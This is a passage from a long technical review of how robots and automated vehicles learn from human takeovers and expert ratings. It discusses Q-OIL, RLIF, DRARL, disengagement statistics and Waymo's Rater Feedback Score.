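On average, policies trained on corrections performed about as well as people using the robot's controls, and policies also trained on the robots' own successes performed much better. People had to work through the robot under strict rules, and in three of the tasks a pause of more than eight seconds counted as failure. Their results therefore don't measure how well they pack phones by hand.

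The six people also differed greatly. One succeeded in all 20 flower trials but only 5 of 20 phone-packing trials. Another succeeded in 12 flower trials and 19 phone-packing trials. Calling someone a "skilled operator" therefore may not mean much unless the task is named.

Corrections collected on a single robot cut success on the stool task from 63.3% to 1.7%, whereas corrections from four robots raised it to 80.0%. The researchers suggest that the policy may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. The experiment can't separate these two effects, but the result is a good reason not to train a robot on only one skilled worker.

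### What eight supervisors did

Most intervention methods make assumptions about when people step in and how good their corrections are. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked those assumptions before proposing their own method, Q-OIL. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks by HIL-SERL's method: lifting an object, moving a can and fitting a square nut over a peg. The 24 runs contained about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps.

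To judge the actions, the researchers first trained a reliable reference policy for each task and an estimate, V, of how close any situation is to success. The reward comes only at the end, so V is roughly γⁿ, where γ is the discount per step and n is the number of steps still needed. A fall in V means the task is further from success.

The robot's individual actions were about equally good just before a takeover and at other times, but the change in V over the preceding steps differed. People tended to take over after progress had stopped or reversed, so a single bad action was a poor predictor of when they would do so.

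This pattern may come partly from the study's procedure. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants stepped in when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were trained to do that, the data partly show that they followed instructions.

The researchers then built a simple model of the timing. It makes a takeover more likely when V has fallen by more than 0.158 over nine steps, which is a clear setback and more than a mere pause. On data that hadn't been used to fit the models, it did better than the alternatives:

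| Model of when people step in | Share of actual takeovers it predicted | Share of its predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 60.6% | 17.5% |
| Quality of the current action | 44.9% | 11.4% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

More than four in five of the progress model's predictions were still wrong. The part of people's timing that the model doesn't explain might reflect judgment it misses, but it could also come from distraction, differences in patience or slow reactions. The model was more useful for choosing between learning methods. When it replaced the human supervisor, six methods ranked in the same order as they had with real people.

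The corrections were worse than most methods assume. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, where chance would give 50%. On average, a person's action during a takeover left the robot needing 3.16 times as many steps to finish as the best available action would have, compared with 1.91 times for human demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended further from the goal than it started.

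These scores may be somewhat unfair to the participants because they depend on an estimate learned alongside the reference policy, and that estimate may be unreliable for methods the policy rarely tried. The researchers found that people and trained robots often preferred different solutions, such as one grasping an object from the left and the other from the right. The participants also had only two camera views and could move the gripper but not rotate it. Even so, a program that copies every correction would learn many poor actions.

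### Rewarding the person's steps

Q-OIL treats a person's correction as a hint about what to try. The robot still gets its reward for finishing the task. Each step under human control also earns a small bonus b, set at 0.025 in the main experiments, so the robot tries actions like the person's more often. If those actions work badly, the task reward eventually outweighs the bonus.

The bonus causes a problem because reinforcement learning passes value backwards, from each situation to the actions that led to it. Suppose a robot gets stuck at step 5 and a person steers it during steps 6, 7 and 8, with a bonus of 0.1 per step and a discount of 0.9. With a single value estimate, the bonuses total 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271 at step 6. They add 0.244 to the value of getting stuck at step 5 and 0.220 to the value of the action at step 4. The robot therefore learns to value getting stuck, because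 bonuses follow when a person takes over.

Q-OIL avoids this with two estimates. In simplified notation, where r is the task reward and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, they learn towards these targets:

- task estimate: Q_task(s, a) → r + γ·Q_task(s′, a′)
- optimistic estimate: Q_opt(s, a) → r + bonus + γ·Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy favors actions with a high optimistic value. But both estimates use the task estimate, which never includes a bonus, for the value of the future. In the example, steps 6, 7 and 8 each gain 0.1, while steps 4 and 5 gain nothing. The bonus therefore makes the person's actions more attractive without doing the same for the mistake that led to them.

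Teegavarapu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a 20-by-20 grid, where a program had to reach a fixed goal. With one estimate, the bonuses spread to all the squares the program had visited and it got stuck, but with two estimates it reached the goal efficiently. In the simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with one estimate got worse as the bonus increased.

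The bonus's influence also fades automatically as the robot improves, because people step in less often and steps with a bonus make up a shrinking share of the data. Q-OIL still weakly encourages the robot to copy the corrections, which sped up learning on the longer task with real supervisors.

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Q-OIL succeeded most often and needed the fewest interventions. HG-DAgger learned to some extent, but HIL-SERL and RLIF did not learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. On a real arm, one person supervised three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of competing methods, and it required almost 30% less human effort.

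The hardest tests used two arms and a pretrained vision-language-action model. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while ordinary reinforcement learning with copied corrections never did. Q-OIL also poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the other method, but with so few attempts that gap could be luck.

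How much Q-OIL helps depends on the supervisor's skill. When simulated supervisors never failed at the task, most methods learned well and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's advantage was largest with the weakest supervisors, whose own success rates were between 42% and 58%. So if a trade's experts could correct a robot as smoothly as they do their own work, simply copying them might be enough.

### Punishing a takeover and rewarding what follows

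RLIF penalises the machine when a person takes over, and Q-OIL gives a bonus while the person is in control. The penalty and the bonus are compatible because they apply to different actions. In the truck example, the driver takes over at step 8. RLIF penalises the truck for keeping its speed at step 7, and Q-OIL rewards the driver's braking from step 8 to step 10. Getting into that position may well have been a mistake, but braking may have been worth trying once the truck was there.

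The second value estimate stops Q-OIL's bonus from passing back to step 7, where it would conflict with RLIF by rewarding the action that RLIF penalises.

RLIF and Q-OIL also rely on the person for different things. RLIF's only reward comes from her decisions to step in, so those decisions have to define what counts as bad. Q-OIL already has a signal for success and uses her actions to reach success sooner. RLIF would therefore suit a task whose results only an expert can judge, as long as the timing of her interventions is a good guide to what went wrong.

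The evidence from the eight supervisors makes that harder. If people step in after a setback that has built up over several steps, the last action before the takeover may be no worse than the others. RLIF then needs more data to work out which earlier actions contributed to the setback. That may be partly why RLIF learned so little in Q-OIL's short test, although it had earlier succeeded with a real supervisor.

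In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the timing in another way. They trained a program to predict whether a person would take over at the next step, and steered a robot hand away from actions where the probability was high. Like Q-OIL, their method kept this signal out of the estimate of the task's value, so that the operator's habits wouldn't distort the estimate.

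The robot hand had 16 joints and did five tasks, including picking up a LEGO piece and opening a drawer. Success rates were 15 to 30 percentage points higher than those of a similar method without the prediction. For example, picking up and placing an object succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 18 of 30 without the prediction. But there was only one operator, who took over only if the robot was about to drop the object or leave its workspace, so the program learned to anticipate interventions that followed a simple, fixed rule.

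### Replacing the person who steps in

A program that can predict takeovers might also be able to perform them. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) built one that repeatedly chooses whether to leave the learning policy in control of a robot arm, guide the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or run a routine assembled from simple motions for that task. It learns which choice works best from the task reward, with a small penalty for using help. It also withholds help at intervals to test how much the policy can now do by itself. A person stays nearby in case of danger.

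Lin and colleagues compared it with HIL-SERL and two earlier automated systems on moving a ring, inserting a tube and a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel:

| Method | Average success | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

UniIntervene intervenes when the estimated value keeps falling, a rule that resembles the pattern in Q-OIL's human data. UniIntervene's successor did better on four of the five tasks while needing almost no human help.

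People still provide the demonstrations, and the task programs include knowledge of how to do each job. But for tasks like these, a person's sense of when to step in seems fairly easy to replace, because the success signal and a few examples contain most of what a learner needs.

### How much of this is tacit judgment

The experiments show that robots can learn from human takeovers, but they are weak evidence that robots can acquire a skilled worker's judgment this way, because hardly any of the supervisors appear to have been domain experts. Q-OIL's participants knew how to operate robots, ROVE's operators were skilled at motion capture, and Physical Intelligence's experts were experts in remote control.

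Most adults can tell whether somebody has folded a towel properly. An electrician may notice that a connector is seated but under strain, while a classifier that checks only whether the plug is in will score the attempt as a full success. Yin and colleagues' operator was supposed to leave out any personal judgment. This makes the experiment cleaner but removes what a study of tacit judgment would need to measure.

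Awkward controls also make a worker's judgment harder to assess. If a master carpenter gave poor corrections through a SpaceMouse, a knob for steering the robot, researchers wouldn't know whether she had misjudged the joint or mishandled the knob. They could ask her to do the same job by hand and by remote control, then have other carpenters inspect both results without knowing which was which. The difference would show how much the controls had worsened her work. None of these studies includes such a test.

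Supporters of reinforcement learning can reasonably answer the complaint about poor corrections by saying that a robot can become more skilled than its teacher. HIL-SERL's robots worked faster than people, and the AgiBot fleet went from 81.0% to 97.3% without any new human actions. The robots that the eight people supervised also came to choose actions with higher estimated values than the corrections they had learned from. This is probably enough for a company that needs robots to put plugs in sockets.

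But in each case, something other than the corrections was used to judge whether the robot had succeeded. Wan and colleagues surveyed about 150 ways to check robot behaviour and found that checks that use few resources and run often tend to reveal less about whether the robot did the task well. A robot that practises against such a check can become very good at passing it while ignoring everything else an expert would care about.

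When only people in the trade can recognise good work, the robot has no separate success signal to help it outperform its teachers. RLIF, which learns from takeovers alone, would then be more relevant than Q-OIL, and the quality of the supervisor's judgment would matter more. A baker could stop a robot each time it was about to spoil a loaf, and other bakers could assess the bread after training. To find out whether the baker's experience mattered, researchers would also need to train a second robot with a supervisor who had never baked.

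## Takeover records from vehicles

Drivers who take over from automated systems on public roads often have years of practice, unlike most people who supervise robots, and many vehicles log the takeover. But the log mostly records that the driver took over, and developers who want to train on it also need to know why.

### Why car owners take over

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla users about two systems. Standard Autopilot is mainly for highways, while Full Self-Driving Beta also handles ordinary streets. The driver has to supervise both. The reasons people gave for taking over come down to five kinds:

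| Reason | Example from the interviews | What it tells a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Error | On a straight road, the car swerves towards a vehicle in the next lane | The car's action was wrong |
| Precaution | The driver won't wait to find out how the car will turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic | The car's plan may have been fine, but the driver didn't trust it |
| Discomfort | The car would probably get through the corners safely, but it "doesn't drive like me" | A safe action can still be unacceptable |
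| Navigation | The car gets into the wrong turn lane | The route was wrong, though the driving may have been fine |
| Whim | The driver wants to accelerate hard away from a traffic light | Nothing |

All five can look the same in a log, and sometimes the driver isn't sure which one applied. One owner feared a head-on collision unless they took over within half a second, but also thought the car would have corrected itself.

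Tacit judgment matters most in takeovers prompted by precaution or discomfort. One driver saw a woman with a dog at a corner and switched the system off. The driver thought the car probably wouldn't hit them but might turn so clumsily that the woman would wonder who was driving. Another said most of their takeovers were to avoid alarming other drivers. These judgments are close to what Collins calls collective knowledge, because they concern what people on that road expect of each other.

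Some takeovers are accidental. Drivers have to nudge the wheel to show they are paying attention, and nudging it a little too hard switches the system off. Drivers also avoid using the system in heavy traffic, in unfamiliar cities or when a spouse objects. These decisions may reflect good judgment, but they don't appear in takeover records.

Nordhoff and De Winter recruited interviewees through online forums, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers. The interviewers asked in general terms why people disengage the system, whereas an interviewer using the critical decision method would go through particular logged takeovers. The study doesn't report how common each reason for disengaging was.

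Nordhoff and De Winter cite a 2021 study of everyday driving by Pnina Gershon and colleagues, in which drivers took over more often to do things the system couldn't, such as passing the vehicle in front, than to escape immediate danger. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger collection of takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Of the takeovers in the raw logs, 35.8% involved navigation, 33.5% lane changes and 22.3% avoiding obstacles. These labels describe the driving problem but not the driver's motive, so a lane-change takeover could have been a correction of an error, a precaution or a matter of taste.

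### What trained test drivers report

Trained safety drivers are paid to watch the car, so they should take over on a whim much less often. The best-known records of their takeovers are the reports that companies testing automated vehicles in California must send to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) used a language model to sort the causes given in reports from 2014 to 2020. Test drivers started 7,761 of the 9,511 disengagements in the paper's breakdown, or 82%.

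| Cause given in the report | Started by the driver | Started by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the vehicle | 2,291 (30%) | 71 (4%) |
| The test driver, for example discomfort or distrust | 1,534 (20%) | 0 |
| Planning | 1,423 (18%) | 775 (44%) |
| Perception | 998 (13%) | 322 (18%) |
| Mapping and general system faults | 781 (10%) | 535 (31%) |
| Other road users, surroundings and other causes | 734 (9%) | 47 (3%) |

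The systems hardly ever handed back control because of how they were steering or braking, but this was the drivers' most common reason for taking over. Drivers therefore noticed a kind of problem that the systems mostly didn't detect in their own driving.

The 20% for discomfort and distrust is probably too low. Zhang, Yang and Zhou left out Apple and Uber because those companies kept repeating the same descriptions. One Uber entry reads "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", so the omission may have removed many precautionary takeovers. The companies also wrote the descriptions themselves, often in only a few words, so a "control" problem could mean that the car was about to hit something or that it braked more sharply than the driver liked.

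Training drivers makes their takeovers more consistent, but it can also replace their judgment with the company's rules. Car owners' takeovers are less consistent, but they include objections to how the car drives that the company may not have thought of.

### Trucks and buses

None of these records come from heavy trucks. At the time, California didn't allow companies to test automated vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more on public roads, so its reports couldn't include them.

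Results from cars may not carry over to trucks. A loaded truck takes longer to stop and its trailer can swing, so a trucker who waited as long as a car driver before taking over would often be too late. Truckers may also feel a load shift through the seat. Developers would need to measure when truckers take over to decide how much of the preceding log to treat as suspect.

*DTCCL* (2025) describes a system for automated buses. After each disengagement, a remote computer generates safe and unsafe variations of the scene by changing what the surrounding road users do while keeping the bus's route. The driving policy then learns to tell the safe variations from the unsafe ones. On urban routes, this improved planning by 48.6% compared with retraining directly on the disengagements. The updates need no human supervision, so the method scales well, but it seems to use little from the driver beyond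 the fact that something went wrong.

### Discarding takeovers with no unusual event

Developers can try to filter out the whims before training. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, began with 2,843 disengagements from robotaxis tested in Beijing and Guangzhou. Their method looks for something odd that happened around the car before the driver stepped in:

1. A program learns from the driving policy's own training history how nearby road users usually move.
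2. For each pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle in the log, it generates 1,000 guesses about where they will be one second later.
3. If the guesses give the real position a probability below 0.01%, the movement counts as unusual.
4. The program works back from the takeover to find when each road user first moved unusually, and treats that as the start of the problem. If nobody did, it discards the takeover as "casual".
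5. For the remaining cases, it builds a simulated scene in which the unusual movement sometimes happens as recorded and sometimes doesn't. The policy practises there by reinforcement learning.

If a cyclist who would normally give way speeds up instead, the program marks the moment the cyclist accelerates, which may be well before the driver reacts. Mixing in scenes where the cyclist behaves normally should keep the car from learning to stop for every bicycle.

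Zhou and colleagues reconstructed 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 of a car overtaking and cutting in. They trained on fewer than 5% of them. All the results come from a simulator:

| Training method | Crossing: collisions | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collisions | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the log | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Starting from a random moment | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
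| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

DRARL's car never hit anyone in the crossing scenes, but it got stuck in 18% of them.

Zhou and colleagues also tried starting the practice at the moment of the takeover, and the policy hardly improved. This supports the theoretical argument that the mistake often comes before the takeover. Starting as early as possible wasn't best either, so it helps to know when the trouble began.

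It is less clear how well the filter works. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 2,400 frames of normal driving, treating each as if a driver had casually taken over. The program found nothing unusual in 92.5% of the frames, or 99.7% when it ignored road users more than 20 metres away. The test included no real casual takeovers, so it shows only that the program rarely flags ordinary traffic as unusual.

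The filter probably also discards much of the tacit judgment. If a robotaxi takes a corner too fast on an empty road, the passenger may feel sick and the safety driver may well take over. DRARL would treat that takeover as casual because no other road user did anything unusual. It also doesn't use how the driver steered or braked afterwards. It rewards the car for speed, progress and avoiding collisions, so the car learns its own way to handle the event.

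### Takeovers in simulators

Real takeover logs are rarely public, so several groups have produced takeovers in simulators. Three report results on Bench2Drive, a test with 220 difficult routes. Its driving score combines how far the car got and penalties for breaking traffic rules, and its success rate is the share of routes finished in time without a violation.

In *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the "expert" is a rule-based program called PDM-Lite, which reads the exact position of everything from the simulator. The program takes control for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs too much from the car's. The car first learns to copy the program's actions, then to prefer them to its own.

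In the first round, copying alone raised the success rate from 25.4% to 29.8%, preferences alone raised it to 33.2%, and both together raised it to 34.9%. After four rounds, the rate was 40.8%. Preferences alone had worked very badly in Cai and colleagues' driving tests, but may have done better here because the car could already drive reasonably well.

In *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the same program serves as the expert, but the system being trained, TakeVLA, writes a short sentence about what to do before it chooses a path. No expert was driving in the second before a takeover, so there is no correct action to copy. The researchers label that second with a warning that fits the coming takeover, such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". TakeVLA is then trained in reconstructions of the scenes, with penalties for collisions and for straying from the expert's path.

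TakeVLA raised the success rate from 64.8% to 73.7%. The average time to collision, the number of seconds before the car would hit something ahead at current speeds, rose from 7.23 to 8.08. In tests of the separate parts, the warnings added 0.46 seconds to this margin but only 0.3 percentage points to the success rate, so labelling the moments before a takeover mainly helped the car keep its distance. Later rounds barely increased the margin further. Gao and colleagues suspect this is because the program has information that the car's front camera can't capture.

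PDM-Lite follows written rules, as did the substitute supervisor in Cai and colleagues' tests. TakeAD and TakeVLA therefore don't show whether such methods would capture a driver's sense that a car "looked wrong".

*CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used takeovers by real people. The car first drove through simulated scenes alone. When it crashed or got stuck, the researchers replayed the scene with a safety driver in a virtual-reality headset, who could take over. The system recorded what the driver did and where they looked. Training then used the driver's action as the preferred option and the car's earlier action as the rejected one.

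In one scene, a pedestrian steps out from behind roadside bushes. The car had sped up because it detected nothing in its way. The human driver slowed on reaching the bushes and began watching the roadside before anyone appeared. After training, the car also slowed where its view of the roadside was blocked, including in another scene where a pedestrian ran out in front of a stopped vehicle.

This is a good example of an absent cue, which would be hard to find in a list of objects the car had detected. But the drivers only entered scenes where the car had already failed, so they had reason to expect trouble. The success rate rose from 20% to 50% on Dev10, a set of ten routes, so the gain was three routes. Most of the rival systems in Fang and colleagues' comparison had driven the full 220 routes, so the claim to have beaten them is weak.

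### Moving a real driver's correction earlier

Ren and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on takeovers from real roads. Their driving model was already running in production cars with several sensor layouts. Ten times a second, it generates 32 possible paths for the next six seconds and follows the one it scores highest. When a driver or safety tester takes over, the car saves data from the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after. After removing recordings with missing sensor data or broken tracks, the researchers had 11,162 takeovers and about 4 million usable frames.

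The difficulty is that the driver's correction often starts late. Ren and colleagues therefore construct better paths for the seconds before the takeover, in four steps:

1. **Make candidates.** The program takes the driver's recorded correction and starts it 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds earlier. It adds the model's 32 planned paths, three randomly altered versions of each, and the path the car really followed. This makes 134 candidates.
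2. **Train a scorer.** A second program learns to rate paths for the scene the car is in. It learns from normal driving, from the human driving after takeovers, and from the fact that a takeover followed certain paths.
3. **Replace some targets.** In the six seconds before a takeover, the best candidate replaces the recorded path, but only if its score is more than 0.1 higher. Everywhere else, the recorded path stays.
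4. **Retrain.** The driving model learns to produce the new targets. The scorer isn't needed in the car.

The earlier truck example shows why the scorer is necessary. Moving the driver's correction forward by one second would make the truck brake hard at step 6, when it only needed to ease off. A smaller shift or one of the truck's own gentler plans might be better.

Ren and colleagues found similar problems with real takeovers. Starting the correction earlier worked well for a missed right turn and for a street cleaner stepping into the car's path. But some shifted paths left the drivable surface during a right turn at night and on a sharply curved ramp. The program also rejects a shift if the starting speed would differ from the car's real speed by more than 5 metres per second, or the heading by more than 30 degrees.

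The researchers tested the retrained models on 596 scenes reconstructed from other real takeovers, 587 of which gave valid results for every method. These are some of the success rates:

| Scene | Deployed model | Direct copying | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
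| Junction | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All scenes | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

The full method succeeded in 63 more scenes than the deployed model and 37 more than direct copying. Copying the recorded paths helped a lot with left turns but made the car perform slightly worse when another vehicle cut in. Drivers probably have to react quickly to a cut-in, so late corrections may do the most harm there.

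The size of the shift seems to matter. With only the half-second shift, success was 75.3%, about the same as direct copying. Adding the 1- and 1.5-second shifts raised it to 75.9%, but using all five shifts raised it to 81.5%. This may mean that many corrections should have begun at least two seconds before the driver acted. The random alterations also had large, uneven effects. Success was 73.2% with no alterations, 81.5% with three per path and 78.6% with five, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single figure.

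Ren and colleagues cite an earlier paper for the general idea of training on road takeovers. Haohan Yang and colleagues published that paper, *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles*, in *Nature Communications* in 2026.

### Why the recorded path makes a poor example

The study's most useful comparison is between two ways for the scorer to treat a takeover. A paired version, modelled on TakeAD, treats the recorded path as better than the one the car had planned. The final version uses a weaker assumption, that the path leading up to a takeover was probably worse than the alternatives.

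In the truck example, suppose the program looks at step 4, two seconds before the takeover. The recorded path covers the next six seconds. For the first two, which include the mistake at step 6, the truck keeps its speed, and then the driver brakes. A paired label marks the whole path as good, so it rewards the late reaction along with the correction.

The rejected plan in each pair is unreliable as well. The car makes a new plan every tenth of a second, so it never carries out most of a six-second plan, and nobody knows whether the rejected one would have ended badly. TakeAD's comparisons are more trustworthy because it compared immediate actions as well as paths, and its expert started driving as soon as a trigger went off.

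The unpaired version uses the loss

log(1 + exp(s_recorded − s_others))

where s_recorded is the score of the recorded path and s_others is a kind of average score for the other candidates. If the recorded path scores 2 and the others 1, the loss is 1.31. If training lowers the recorded path's score to 0, the loss falls to 0.31. This pushes the recorded path down without saying which alternative is right. The scorer works that out from ordinary driving and from what people did after they took over.

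| How the scorer learned | Pre-takeover targets replaced | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Matching recorded driving, plus paired preferences | 29.0% | 76.3% |
| Matching recorded driving only | 39.8% | 77.2% |
| Full method | 34.4% | 81.4% |
| Full method without limits on replacement | 77.9% | 79.4% |

Adding paired preferences worked slightly worse than using no preferences at all. The scorer had learned to favour the recorded paths, so it kept more of them as targets. But replacing more targets doesn't guarantee better performance, because the full method replaced fewer than simple matching did and performed better.

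One weakness of this approach is that the six seconds before every takeover count as bad driving, even if the driver took over only to enjoy a mountain road. Ren and colleagues don't sort takeovers by reason. They rely on the scorer, which can still give a path a high score if it resembles good driving elsewhere, and about two thirds of the pre-takeover targets stayed as recorded. This is less strict than DRARL's filter and gives takeovers for discomfort some chance of influencing the car. Nobody has checked whether the replaced paths were the ones the drivers objected to.

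### What counted as success

The test is closed-loop and runs in computer reconstructions of real places, but other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. A driver behind won't slow down if the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, and an oncoming driver won't make room. This could make the results better or worse than they would be on a real road.

Automated checks decided whether the car had succeeded. Ren and colleagues list checks for whether the model produced a valid path and whether the car hit a moving object, an obstacle or a kerb. A car can pass these checks even if it takes the wrong exit or alarms its passengers. The test may hardly measure navigation, which was the largest category in the raw logs.

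The deployed model passed the checks in 70.87% of the reconstructed scenes with no driver to step in, even though every scene came from a takeover. Some scenes may have become easier in reconstruction, but the result suggests that many of the drivers weren't preventing a crash and took over for reasons the checks don't cover.

Ren and colleagues haven't reported the obvious next test, which is to put the retrained model in cars and see whether the same drivers object to it less often. They mention that World Engine, another 2026 system, improved in on-road tests, but it used fleet logs to generate dangerous situations and didn't learn directly from drivers' corrections. Training separate models on takeovers by safety testers and by ordinary drivers would also help. Ren and colleagues combined the two groups, so their results can't show whether professional experience makes a takeover more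 useful.

### Counting disengagements as a measure of quality

Companies and journalists often compare automated vehicles by how far they drive between disengagements. Zhou and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 kilometres in the United States. One of the Tesla owners had never driven more than about one kilometre with Full Self-Driving Beta without a disengagement. The Tesla was almost certainly worse, but the drivers, the roads and the definition of a disengagement also differed.

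California's rule covers cases where a vehicle needs to disengage, which leaves companies some room to decide which cases count. The Tesla owner counted every time they "had to do something". A company can also improve its figure by testing on quieter roads, and owners can similarly improve theirs by switching the system off before a difficult junction.

Even with the same cars and roads, the number of takeovers depends on both the car's mistakes and the driver's caution. Suppose drivers take control 100 times in a month, 20 times because of errors and 80 times as a precaution. An update halves the errors to 10, but the new software makes drivers nervous, and they take control 95 times as a precaution. The count rises to 105 although the car has improved. If a bad update instead doubles the errors to 40, but drivers have come to trust the car and take control as a precaution only 40 times,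 the count falls to 80.

Good systems also disengage too rarely for the count to be precise. At 47,000 kilometres per disengagement, a fleet would record about 21 disengagements in a million kilometres. Chance alone would often change that number by four or five, which is enough to hide a 20% improvement.

For these reasons, disengagement counts are a poor way to compare companies or estimate how safe a car is. A company can still use them to compare its old and new software if the same trained drivers test both on the same routes without knowing which one is running. One Tesla owner already does a rough version of this by trying each update on the same stretches of road, though the owner knows which update it is. The company's drivers should also give a reason for each takeover straight afterwards, so that the company can measure falls in errors and in discomfort separately.

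Individual takeovers are more useful to developers than the total number. Each one is a test case that a person found difficult or unpleasant, and Ren and colleagues' test shows how to run a new model through hundreds of them. For such a test to measure more than collisions, someone with driving experience would have to watch the results and say whether they would still have taken the wheel.

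## Experts' scores and comments on recorded performance

Developers can also show people a recording and ask them to score what the car did or might have done, without waiting for a driver to take the wheel. The best-documented example comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 4,021 rare road events, such as furniture in the lane, a flock of birds or a falling scooter. For 1,984 of them, raters scored three paths the car could have taken over the next five seconds. The other 2,037 are for training and have no scores.

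Waymo used human raters because automatic measures handle such events badly. The usual measure, distance error, is the average distance between a model's plan and the recorded car's path. It penalises a plan for passing an obstacle on the left if the recorded car passed on the right. Rule-based safety scores need the exact position of everything nearby, which is hard to supply for a flock of birds. They also mark a car down for leaving the road, even to avoid a crash.

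### Choosing the moment and the paths

Each recording lasts 20 seconds and shows the view from eight cameras. Software searched Waymo's driving logs for 11 categories of event, and people then threw out the ordinary examples. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, the software picked out 6,888 miles and people kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total.

Labelers watch the whole recording, decide what the car should have done, mark the critical moment when a decision was needed, and write down why they chose it. Their instructions ask for the earliest moment when the event is visible, but also for a frame in which the car has already started to respond. That may make the test easier, because models receive the car's motion over the previous four seconds, and a slight loss of speed could reveal that the car should brake. The labelers also do some of the expert's work for the model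 by deciding when something needs attention, which was most of what the truck driver did when a car "looked wrong".

A prediction program then generates up to 64 possible paths from the critical moment. Software sorts them by features such as speed and lane changes, and keeps a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The labelers choose three of these. At least one has to be appropriate driving, and the others should show different and possibly worse behaviour. Labelers don't draw their own paths, so if the program didn't generate what an expert would have done, that option never gets a score.

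### Ten points, minus faults

Every path starts with 10 points, and the rater takes some off:

- 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time;
- 1 point for needless or sudden braking, or for inefficiency, such as hesitating or reacting to someone far away;
- more, at the rater's discretion, when a path has several faults at once.

A path needs at least 6 points to count as safe and feasible.

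Raters can still use a good deal of tacit judgment under these rules. Nobody has defined a near-miss in metres or a timely reaction in seconds, so raters rely on their own sense of both. They also use judgment to pick the critical moment and the three paths, before any rule applies. But the rules limit which judgments can affect the score. A rater who worried, like one of the Tesla owners, about how a clumsy turn would look to a woman at the corner would have to record that concern as inefficiency or ignore it.

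The total also doesn't show why a path lost points. A score of 8 can mean one safety fault, or one needless brake and one hesitation. "Safety" here includes collisions, so under the rules as written, a path that hits a cyclist but is otherwise lawful, prompt and efficient scores 8, well above the minimum for a safe path. In practice, a collision would often also involve a late reaction or a broken law, which brings the score down to 6 or 4, and the rater can then deduct more. A path with one fault of every kind still has 2 points left, so raters can give a 0 or 1 only by using their discretion or by deducting twice for the same kind of fault. Scores for the worst driving therefore depend most on raters' own sense of how bad something is, and Xu and colleagues give no scale for it.

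### Turning three scores into a score for any plan

Raters can't look at every plan that every new model produces. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) instead compares a model's plan with the three rated paths at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Against one rated path, the plan gets

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0), where m = max(Δlng / τlng, Δlat / τlat)

The rater's score for the path is s. Δlng and Δlat are the plan's lengthwise and sideways distances from the path, and τlng and τlat are the limits on those distances. If the rated path starts at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or more, the limits are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. At lower starting speeds the limits shrink, to as little as half these values. A plan inside both limits gets the full score s. The program takes the best result among the three paths, averages the results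 for 3 and 5 seconds, and raises any total below 4 to 4.

Suppose the car is travelling at more than 11 metres per second, and the only rated path near its plan has a score of 8. At 3 seconds the plan is 6 metres off lengthwise, so m is 6/4 = 1.5 and the score is 8 × 0.1^0.5, or about 2.5. At 5 seconds the plan is inside the limits and scores 8. The average is about 5.3.

Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the rules page for its 2025 competition, describes this slightly differently. Its rules match the plan to the closest rated path rather than the best-scoring one, and they could be read as raising the 2.5 to 4 before averaging, which would give the example a score of 6.0.

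The formula is forgiving about small delays and harsh about longer ones. Suppose the truck from the earlier examples should slow down gently, by 2 metres per second every second, and a rater gave that path a 10. Here is what happens if a plan starts braking late and no other rated path is near:

| Start of braking | Too far ahead at 3 s | Too far ahead at 5 s | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0 m | 0 m | 10 |
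| 0.5 seconds late | 2.75 m | 4.75 m | 10 |
| 1 second late | 5 m | 9 m | 5.6 |
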